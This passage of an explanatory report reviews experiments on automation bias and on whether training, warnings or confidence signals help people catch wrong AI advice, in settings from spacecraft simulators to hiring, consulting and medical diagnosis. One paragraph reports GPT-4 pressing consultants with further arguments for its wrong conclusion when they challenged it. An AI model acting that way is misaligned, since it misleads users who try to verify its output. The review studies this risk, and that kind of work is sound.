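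Two of the 44 students (4.5%) who had already seen the aid give a false diagnosis followed its final false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had only heard the warning. The students who had seen an early failure also looked up slightly more of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis (97.4% compared with 92.0%), with no detectable increase in the time they took. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the first failure and gradually rose as correct diagnoses followed, but they kept checking at the higher level for the rest of the session.

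These results favor experience over warnings, but they rest on only 11 errors. If one more student in the experienced group had followed the false diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The early failure also came during the working session, at most two hours before the final one, which favored the training because students had little time to forget it.

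### Looking without seeing

The click records suggest that persuading people to look is not always enough, contrary to Skitka's hopeful conclusion. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 students diagnose faults, some with an aid and the rest by hand. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it, although 93% of those without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

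Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they did when the aid was right. To find out what such students had taken in, the researchers stopped the 88-student experiment as soon as each person had decided on the final diagnosis and asked what the readings had been. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings, but four of the five could not report them correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it should have been if the aid had been right, when it was in fact far too low. Only one student knew the readings and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

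More checking therefore doesn't guarantee fewer commission errors. Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had completed every step of the check. A record that a manager opened an applicant's file before accepting the system's ranking gives an employer about as much information as the click logs gave in these cases. Training that teaches a checking routine could produce logs that show every check completed and still leave many of the errors in place. This is a reason to judge a course by how often people follow wrong advice, with checking as a secondary measure.

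### How reviewers judged training at the time

Reviewers disagreed about what the simulator studies meant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias in beginners or experts, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Two years later, Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias that focused on clinical decision support (software that advises doctors and nurses). According to Kupfer and colleagues, that review counted responsibility, information and training among the successful remedies, and also found that the software's design mattered, for instance how prominently it displayed a recommendation.

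Much of the disagreement is over whether training must prevent errors or only reduce them to count as effective. Skitka's warning cut commission errors by a third, but the average student still followed two or three of the six wrong directives. A reviewer could fairly call that a success or a failure. Manzey, who co-wrote the 2010 review, was more hopeful by 2012, when he and his colleagues suggested that direct experience of failures might be an effective countermeasure. But the experiments available to both sets of reviewers were small, and most tested people within hours of the training. They were a better reason to run further trials of training than to rely on it.

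### From the simulator to the office

Some of these findings probably apply to office staff. Both pilots and students showed automation bias, so expertise alone is a poor defense. There is little reason to expect a bare instruction to "always check the output" to work better in an office than it did in Skitka's simulator, where students had just heard it and knew they were in a study. The difference between knowing that an aid can fail and having seen it fail is also likely to matter, because a slide-only course can only tell staff that failures happen.

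The training itself is harder to transfer. Participants in the simulators could always check the automated advice with a glance or a click, and they knew which instruments to trust. A manager who reads an AI system's summary of 40 customer complaints has no instrument that is always right, so she would have to check the summary by reading the complaints, which it was supposed to save her from doing.

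People in simulators also find out quickly when they are wrong. In the spacecraft task, a repair took 60 seconds, and the alarm stayed red if the diagnosis was wrong. Someone who rejects a good applicant on a system's advice will probably never learn how well that applicant would have done. Office staff can therefore follow wrong advice for years without the kind of experience that made Manzey's students more careful. To provide that experience, an employer would have to build practice cases with known errors and show staff the answers afterwards.

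Another difference is that the experiments lasted only a few hours, while the effects of working with automation normally develop over months and years, as Manzey and colleagues point out. They thought their engineering students were fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, but they could not say how the short timescale had affected the size of the results. The students also did not work under a manager with a target, so the experiments did not test deference under that kind of pressure.

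Finally, the simulated aids did not change, so someone who learned that the spacecraft aid misdiagnosed faults could use that knowledge until the end of the session. A supplier may replace the model behind an office AI system several times a year, and the new version can make fewer of the old mistakes and some new ones. Since practice with one kind of failure did little to prepare people for another, training cases written for last year's system may prepare staff for errors that no longer occur. Employers also cannot count on staff to notice the change. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants received immediate feedback on their performance while working with an aid whose reliability shifted between blocks of trials. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability and did not follow the later changes.

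## Experiments with recruiters, consultants, managers and officials

Later experiments used office tasks instead of simulators. Two of them, one on a hiring dashboard and one with management consultants, instructed only some participants, so they bear directly on training. Others varied the label on a piece of work or the source of a score, and they help to show what other influences training has to counteract.

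### A warning about a hiring dashboard

Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people who were not HR professionals to shortlist job applicants using a dashboard. Nine in ten were full-time students, most of them in psychology, and only ten participants had any experience in human resources. They imagined themselves as recruiters filling two posts, head of a marketing department and manager of a psychosocial facility, and had up to ten minutes per post to pick five of ten applicants.

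For each post, the researchers planted three errors in the dashboard's ratings. It rated two applicants too high although they lacked an essential requirement, and another too low because it did not recognize the academic title "Magister". The opening screen showed only ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open the applicants' profiles to find the errors. From there, they could also open transcripts of applicants answering a chatbot's questions about their personality.

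The experiment combined each of three sets of instructions with each of two displays. Everyone read how to use the dashboard. One group also read how the AI had scored the applicants, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law protects applicants from purely automated decisions, so participants had to verify the dashboard's assessment. This group was also told that they were responsible for the selection and would have to explain it afterwards. The display showed either one percentage score per applicant or separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

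The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first post, warned participants opened an average of 15.2 detailed profile pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on the chatbot transcripts and opened 2.3 transcript pages, compared with 15 seconds and 1.2 pages in the control group. These effects were medium-sized, between 0.55 and 0.67 standard deviations. But only four of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly between the two groups, and three of those four concerned the transcripts, which contained none of the planted errors.

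The reminder of responsibility had no detectable effect on checking, although participants who received it reported feeling more responsible than the control group did (3.50 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Both the warned group and the responsibility group had been told to verify, so the information about errors probably explains the warning's effect. That fits Skitka's flight experiment, in which the order to verify made no reliable difference without a warning. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that the reminder made little difference because people in an experiment expect to be evaluated anyway.

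The warning did not improve selections. The warned group picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each post. The control group picked 4.10 for the first post and 4.46 for the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. Since every group scored above four, the warning could not have raised the scores much. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed an average improvement of half an applicant on the first post. The score is only an indirect measure of over-reliance, because it counts the suitable applicants chosen, not how often people accepted the two applicants the dashboard had overrated.

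Participants who opened more profile pages chose better, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49. But the warning increased some checking without measurably improving choices, and a correlation cannot establish that getting people to check more will improve their decisions.

Warned participants nevertheless rated the quality of their decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 in the control group. Two of the four statements in that scale were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked, so the rating was partly another measure of checking. An employer who evaluated the same warning with a feedback form would have concluded that it worked.

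Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating such warnings regularly. They also doubt that information alone is enough, and propose that employers plant errors in the real system and point them out when staff miss them. This would give staff the kind of experience that worked best in the spacecraft simulator, but their experiment did not test it.

### Consultants who learned to use GPT-4

A much larger experiment with professionals raises the possibility that instruction in using a tool increases over-reliance. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. They had good reason to try hard, because the firm named the top 20% to supervisors, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition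 that counted toward annual bonuses.

The researchers and BCG designed one task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to advise the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given only the instructions and the material. Another group developed a new shoe, from first ideas to marketing, which GPT-4 did well.

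Within each task, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering (how to word requests to get better answers from a language model).

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
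| Brand task: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Shoe task: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

Access to GPT-4 clearly reduced the share of correct answers on the brand task, but the evidence that the overview reduced it further is weaker. If the overview made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 70.6% and 60% would arise by chance in 8% to 10% of experiments, so the gap is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the overview's effect between a gain of about one percentage point and a loss of more than 20.

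Consultants who had seen the overview also finished the brand task significantly faster than those who had GPT-4 alone. On the shoe task, according to an earlier version of the paper, they copied more of the model's text, and graders scored their work slightly but significantly higher. These results are what one would expect if the overview had taught people to get more out of GPT-4 and to use more of its output. That habit would have helped on tasks the model was good at, but it would have led them to the wrong brand more often on the brand task.

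The experiment did not measure over-reliance directly, because consultants could also reach the wrong answer without the model. About one in six did so in the group that had no AI. The faster work also does not prove that people checked less, since someone who writes better prompts may need fewer of them.

How to interpret the result depends partly on what the overview included about errors. The article describes the overview as videos and documents that outlined and illustrated effective ways to use the tool. This is what we earlier called instruction in the tool, and the description doesn't mention practice at catching errors. BCG's account of the experiment adds that participants who were warned about wrong answers still did not challenge the model's output. If the warning was a remark in a set of videos about prompting, the experiment mainly tested the effect of teaching people to use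 the tool. If the warning was prominent, the result is also evidence that warnings fail. The published description doesn't show how prominent it was, so the experiment doesn't prove that warnings fail.

The experiment does not show that training consultants to use AI is harmful overall. It included only one task on which GPT-4 was wrong, and its designers chose the task for that reason. An office where the model is right nine times out of ten might do much better with the overview. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might solve the brand case without help. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* makes the more durable point that people cannot easily tell which tasks a model does badly, because it may do one task well and fail at another that seems equally hard to them. Even elite consultants working on familiar problems were right more often without the tool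 on the brand case.

Their wrong answers were also harder for others to catch. Graders who had not been told the correct solution rated the arguments of consultants with GPT-4 as more coherent than those of consultants without it, even when both had recommended the wrong brand.

Some consultants did question the model. Randazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied what happened when BCG consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers by checking facts, pointing out problems or disagreeing. The model often replied with further arguments for its original conclusion, sometimes with an apology or new analysis. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites this persuasiveness as adding to the risk of over-reliance. Randazzo and colleagues described conversations and had no comparison group, so their study cannot show how many consultants would have reached the right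 answer if the replies had been less persuasive. But it does suggest that asking a model whether it is sure is a poor substitute for going back to the source, in this case the interview notes. A course on prompting could easily omit this lesson.

### Drafts from an "AI employee"

Staff also learn what kind of thing an AI system is from courses and announcements, and some employers now present it as a colleague. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organization listed AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) on its organization or workflow charts.

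The researchers then invited the same managers to an experiment in which they had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from one of their direct reports, either an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same whichever source was named. Of the 857 managers who finished, 813 passed an attention check and were included in the analysis.

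Across all managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The results that attracted attention come from managers whose organizations already had AI agents on the org chart.

Among those managers, the "AI employee" label lowered the accuracy of review by 16% compared with the "AI tool" label. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that really were errors. It fell from 0.44 to about 0.37. The share of errors caught fell from 37% to about 30%, and the share of managers who asked for another person to review the documents rose from 50% to 72%. Managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 more to the AI system.

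The word "employee" alone does not explain this, because the same managers reviewed the human Alex's drafts no less accurately than the AI tool's. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, an article in HRD, a trade magazine for HR managers, Wiles says that managers with an AI employee seem to think of the checking as "already not my job". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass repeats an example from one of the research team's interviews. An organization had named its agent Kevin, and people reacted to errors by asking why Kevin had made a mistake.

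The rise in requests for review can also be interpreted more favourably. Almost everyone asked for a second reviewer when it was free, so the researchers tied payment to the decision. Managers who asked for review earned money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught more. Since the average manager caught about four in ten, asking was usually the right choice. Among managers with AI agents on the chart, the "AI employee" label also made these requests correspond more closely to how well the managers had done. They may have passed the work on because they knew they had not checked it properly. That is better than signing it off, but it requires a second reviewer who reads the document more carefully than the first.

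I would not build a policy on these numbers alone.

The subgroup was small, with about 190 managers, or some 60 for each label, if it made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey. The shift in responsibility is less certain than the fall in accuracy, since the difference between these managers and the rest was significant only at the 10% level. The study also did not randomly assign organizations to put AI on their charts. Those that did so were larger and more often in technology, although Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, industry or managers' own use of AI reproduced the pattern. Their paper was still a preliminary draft in March 2026, and three of its four authors work for BCG's research institute. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers in the study found 18% fewer errors, but does not mention that the effect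 was limited to a minority of them.

The survey gives another reason to distrust what people report about their own checking. Managers in organizations with AI agents on the chart were more likely than others to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% compared with 59%). They were also more likely to use generative AI every week. Yet they were the group that caught fewer errors because of a label, so familiarity with AI evidently did not protect them.

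None of these managers received training, so the experiment cannot show what a course would have achieved. It does suggest that an employer could undo a course's message by the way it introduces the system. For example, a trainer may tell a manager that she has to check every draft, but her employer may then list ALEX-3 among her direct reports, with a job description that includes drafting the budget.

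### A score from an algorithm or from a consultant

Public officials often receive a score alongside other evidence about a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people in the Netherlands give such a score more weight when it comes from an algorithm. Participants acted as school board members choosing which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that consultants had.

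The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, and in some versions had the best. A participant who let that teacher go had therefore followed the score over the written evidence.

Few participants followed the score. In the first study, with 605 citizens, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants'. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the combined figures were 11.1% and 10.5%. In the third study, with 1,345 civil servants, the odds that an official followed the score were 46% lower when it came from an algorithm, a statistically significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc say they found no automation bias.

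That conclusion depends on their definition, which was a greater willingness to follow an algorithm than to follow a human expert. Their design could not detect a failure to search for evidence, because the contradictory evidence was in the same small table as the score. Skitka's written scenarios had already suggested that people show no general preference for a computer when both sources are equally visible. The Dutch studies support that finding with far more people, including officials. They don't show what officials do when the contradictory evidence is many pages into a file they have only a few minutes to read.

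It is also unclear whether following the score was a mistake. All participants read that it predicted teachers' performance with 95% accuracy. Someone who believed that claim could reasonably follow the score, and the great majority who rejected the score may have relied too little on good advice. Because the studies had no correct answer, they cannot measure over-reliance or under-reliance.

### Selective adherence

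Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person it concerns. Someone who does this still questions some recommendations, so their overall rate of agreement with the system may look reasonable.

In the second study, some participants saw a typical Dutch surname for the teacher with the lowest score, and others saw a Moroccan one, El Amrani. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher was called El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. The difference was significant on the one-sided test the researchers had preregistered (p = 0.042), but would not have been on the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083).

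Most of the difference came from people who thought that consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share who followed it rose from 6.2% for a Dutch name to 12.9% for a Moroccan one. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the share rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. The study was too small to establish that the two groups differed, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasonably treat the result as selective adherence to advice in general. But the findings offer little support for the fear that people feel freer to act on their prejudices when the advice comes from an algorithm.

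The pattern did not recur among officials. In the third study, civil servants were less likely to let the low-scoring teacher go when she had a Moroccan name, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. The survey was conducted in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a benefits scandal involving a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias.

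### Did awareness make the difference?

If the explanation is right, it is encouraging for training, because a course can also raise awareness. Some of the evidence supports the explanation. About 63% of the officials said they knew that public bodies used algorithms, compared with 21% of the citizens who received algorithmic advice in the earlier studies. A third of the officials mentioned the benefits scandal when asked for an example, and many added unprompted criticism. Officials' reluctance to follow the algorithm was also linked to knowing that public bodies used algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

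But the comparison between citizens and officials cannot isolate the effect of the scandal. The two groups differed in occupation and age, and they took part almost a year apart. No one had tested officials before the scandal, and they might have treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher no worse then either. Civil servants may have more practice than the public in applying rules equally, or they may have learned not to reveal a preference in a survey run by a government-owned panel. The second possibility is serious because the survey took place in the weeks after a government had fallen over discrimination. An official might answer carefully in a survey and still accept a similar recommendation at work without questioning it.

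The link with knowledge about government algorithms is also weaker than it looks. Officials were not randomly assigned to learn about these algorithms, so those who knew about them may already have been more skeptical or better informed. Knowledge of biased algorithms would also not explain why officials treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher more favorably when the score came from human consultants. General alertness to ethnic discrimination would explain this better.

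Even if awareness did cause the change, decisions may not have improved. Officials became less willing to follow a score because it came from an algorithm, even though they had been told it was 95% accurate. That could be sensible caution or a prejudice against algorithms. To find out, researchers would have to remind a randomly chosen group of officials of the scandal, then give them and the other officials advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

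Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) came closer to such a test in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a hiring experiment. Participants chose between equally qualified applicants with help from a simulated AI system, which in some conditions favored applicants of a particular race. When its recommendations were biased, participants' choices largely followed the bias. Before seeing the applicants, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and job status. They were more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype.

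That is better evidence for awareness than the Dutch comparison, because the researchers controlled the timing of the exercise. But the exercise drew people's attention to their own associations and taught them nothing about AI. It also came immediately before the hiring task, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts. Because the applicants were equally qualified, the experiment measured whether people resisted a skewed pattern of recommendations, which is a different skill from noticing that the system has misread one applicant's degree.

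## Clinical trials with physicians who had taken an AI literacy course

Medical trials come closer to testing whether people notice an error in a particular case, because researchers can plant a mistake in the advice about one patient and physicians have the expertise to find it. In three trials in Pakistan, every participant had taken an AI literacy course.

### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

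An older experiment, which Sánchez reviews, tested whether professional experience protects people from wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

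| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not eliminate it. The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a manager who saw only those cases would not have known that experience mattered. Wrong suggestions probably lowered performance more than they would in ordinary screening, because three in ten suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

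This kind of experience is mostly knowledge of mammograms and takes years to acquire. An AI literacy course takes hours and is mostly about AI, so we can't predict its effect from the mammography results.

### The trial with 44 trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and his colleagues ran a trial from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), the course covered what language models can do, prompt engineering and critical evaluation of AI output. The trial's registration, LUMS's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content. This was much more training than the overview of prompting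 that the BCG consultants saw. But the registration does not mention practice with wrong advice, which worked best in the spacecraft simulator.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, as well as conventional reference sources. For a randomly assigned half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The other half had access to recommendations without planted errors. The trial's registration called for errors that were subtle but clinically significant, and that a trained doctor should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research for doctors.

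Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the top diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (whole answer) | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

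After statistical adjustment, the difference in diagnostic accuracy was 14.0 percentage points. The published article gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) of 9.1 to 18.9, and the earlier preprint gave 8.3 to 19.7. Each group had 22 physicians instead of the planned 25, but the difference was well above the 8 points the trial was designed to detect.

If these averages cover all six cases, as the registration implies, they understate how much the wrong advice lowered scores. The adjusted difference on the three cases with wrong advice would be about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the other three. Scores also varied more in the group that saw errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 compared with 19.7), as one would expect if wrong advice made some answers much worse and did not harm others.

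The size of the gap also depends on the marking scheme. LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a plan registered in April, allowed two points for the best top diagnosis and up to two for each piece of evidence. The other registration allowed 18 points for the best top diagnosis, nine for a reasonable alternative and one for each correct piece of evidence, so a physician who described the evidence well but named the wrong disease would lose a large share of the marks. This weighting is defensible because the top diagnosis largely determines a patient's treatment, but it makes the overall score more sensitive to wrong advice.

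The physicians were also free to ignore ChatGPT and faced no pressure from superiors or targets to agree with it. Any undue reliance in this trial was therefore automation bias rather than deference under pressure.

### No untrained comparison group

The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it cannot show whether training made them less so, because every physician had taken a course. If untrained physicians had lost 25 points to the same errors, the course would have prevented nearly half of the harm. If they had lost 14, it would have made no difference, and if they had lost 8, it would have made physicians more vulnerable. The results are compatible with all three possibilities. Sánchez also concludes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

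To estimate that effect, researchers would need four groups, made up of trained and untrained physicians who each saw either error-free or flawed advice. The protection from the course would be

(loss from errors among untrained physicians) − (loss from errors among trained physicians).

Such a trial would have to be much larger. With 22 physicians in each of the four groups and results as variable as these, the margin of error on that difference would be about 7 points in either direction. If the course prevented a quarter of the harm, or 3.5 points, a trial of that size would probably not detect the effect.

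In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining 94 students did. The students whose accuracy worsened had therefore noticed the chatbot's influence, but apparently could not tell that it was harmful. Here too, everyone attended the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether more students would have done worse without it.

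### What trained physicians gained from a language model

Qazi and his colleagues had already tested the benefits of access to a language model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 60 trained physicians who took part between December 2024 and May 2025, of whom 58 finished. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the model and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Those with the model averaged 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for the others, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case, with no detectable difference in time.

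The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so on average they would have done better by copying its answers. Yet physicians outscored the model in 31% of cases, according to a statement by LUMS. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. A course that made physicians reject more advice, whether right or wrong, would probably have lowered their scores. They needed to recognize the minority of cases in which their own answers were better than the model's.

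This trial did not test whether the course worked. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required all participants to have at least ten hours of training, and the two groups differed in whether they had access to the model. But the abstract of a talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), credits the 27.5-point gain to a "structured AI literacy intervention", so an employer who read only the abstract would think that researchers had tested the course itself. The abstract also describes the 14-point loss in the later trial as relative to "unassisted physicians", although the comparison group could consult error-free advice.

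Comparing this trial with the older GPT-4 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, also doesn't establish that the course helped. The older trial did not require such a course, and access to the model made a difference of only 2 points, 25 fewer than in this trial. But the trials differed in other ways that could each explain a large part of the gap. Physicians in the older trial scored 74% without the model, compared with 42.6% in this one, so they had far less to gain. The trials also used different versions of the model and took place in different health systems.

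### Colleagues' mistakes and calibrated trust

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to treating the 44-physician trial as evidence that AI poses a special danger. They argue that wrong information from a colleague also harms a physician's reasoning, and that the aim should be calibrated trust, which means trusting advice as much as it deserves. A physician who never followed wrong advice would probably also reject much good advice.

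The first part of the objection is correct for this trial. Both groups could consult advice from ChatGPT, so the comparison measures the effect of errors in the advice, not the effect of getting it from a machine. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount. But automation bias does not require people to trust a machine more than a colleague. A hospital that installs a language model still needs to know how often staff fail to catch the model's mistakes, even if they would also fail to catch a colleague's.

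Another problem is that the comparison with error-free advice combines two effects. Physicians who saw a wrong recommendation lost the help a correct one would have given them, and the wrong one may also have misled them. Only the second effect involves a failure on their part. A physician who ignored the wrong advice would still tend to score lower than one who had received correct advice.

The lost help could be large. In the 60-physician trial, access to the model was worth 27.5 points. Suppose correct advice was worth as much in the 44-physician trial, and that wrong advice left physicians exactly where they would have been without any. Errors in half of the cases would then lower the average score by

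0.5 × 27.5 = 13.75 points,

which is almost the whole of the observed 14. This is only a rough calculation, because the trials had different comparison groups and their registrations describe different marking schemes. The physicians with error-free advice in the later trial also scored much higher than those with the model in the earlier one, which suggests easier cases or more generous marking. Still, it shows that a 14-point loss could arise with little or no automation bias.

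A third group with no AI advice would have separated the two effects, as the unaided students did in the spacecraft simulator. The planted errors in the medical trial were meant to be identifiable by a trained doctor, so they probably misled some physicians, but it is unclear how many. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below its baseline.

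Calibrated trust is a better aim than general suspicion of AI, but the trial's average scores do not measure it. A physician who accepted every recommendation would have scored very well in the group with error-free advice and poorly in the other group. To measure calibration, researchers would need to know how often each physician followed wrong advice and how often each rejected correct advice.

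### An accuracy cue and a traffic light

The group's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a signal of when to be careful. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could again choose whether to consult ChatGPT. In three of the cases, its advice contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted deliberately.

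The signal had two parts. At the top of the panel, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test questions, a cue that reminded them the model makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation, they saw a numerical rating and a colored light for that case.

Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) produced the rating, according to the registration LUMS filed under the same title. Each model generated a score for its confidence in the recommendation, and the average score determined the color.

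- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the test questions.
- Orange meant that it was above that figure but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even then.

*Mitigating Automation Bias* reports that physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate. The paper was still a preprint in June 2026, and the trial's data were not yet public. The 7.6-point gain is not directly comparable with the 14 points that physicians lost in the 2025 trial, because the two trials used different models and made different comparisons.

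All the physicians had been trained, so the result shows that a signal can improve on training alone, but not whether untrained physicians would have gained as much. The trial also could not separate the effects of the signal's two parts, because physicians saw both or neither. The accuracy cue resembles a warning, while the light provides new evidence in the form of ChatGPT's own rating and a second opinion from two other models. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better information rather than more careful thinking.

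A green light on wrong advice can encourage a physician to accept an error she might otherwise have caught, while a red light on correct advice can lead her to waste time on a needless check or reject a correct diagnosis. The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases, so it does not show how physicians fared when the color was misleading. The registration includes a plan to compare results by color, but that would show the effect of misleading signals only if some cases included them.

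The light cannot be green if any model's confidence is below 100%, but one model's doubt may not be enough to turn it red. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and two models are 100% confident in a wrong recommendation. The light turns red only if the third model's confidence is below 70%, which brings the average under 90%. At 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange, even though the third model's confidence score gives a serious reason for doubt.

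Planted errors may also make the light look more reliable than it would be in a clinic. The researchers, not GPT-5.1, introduced these errors, so GPT-5.1 had a fair chance of rating the altered recommendation as doubtful. In a clinic, it would be rating its own mistakes and may well rate them as reliable. The other two models give some protection, but they could make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar material. The trial did not test the light on genuine errors.

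The frequency of errors matters too. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 100 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, it turns red 45 times, and 40 of those warnings are justified. If only ten are wrong, it turns red 17 times, and only eight are justified. Most red lights would then be false alarms, and a physician in a clinic might start to ignore them. The other two wrong recommendations would appear under an orange or green light, among 81 right ones. She would have to catch those two with her own medical knowledge, after many cases without a red light.

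## Experiments that compare kinds of training, and training with changes to the task

Several experiments with students and online participants compared trained people with untrained ones, which none of the trials of physicians in Pakistan did. Other experiments compared different kinds of lessons. Most participants solved puzzles or school exercises for little or no money. They had no professional knowledge to check the AI's answer against and no caseload to get through, so these experiments cannot show how large an effect would be among staff. The experiments also did not test deference under pressure.

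### Lessons that people read

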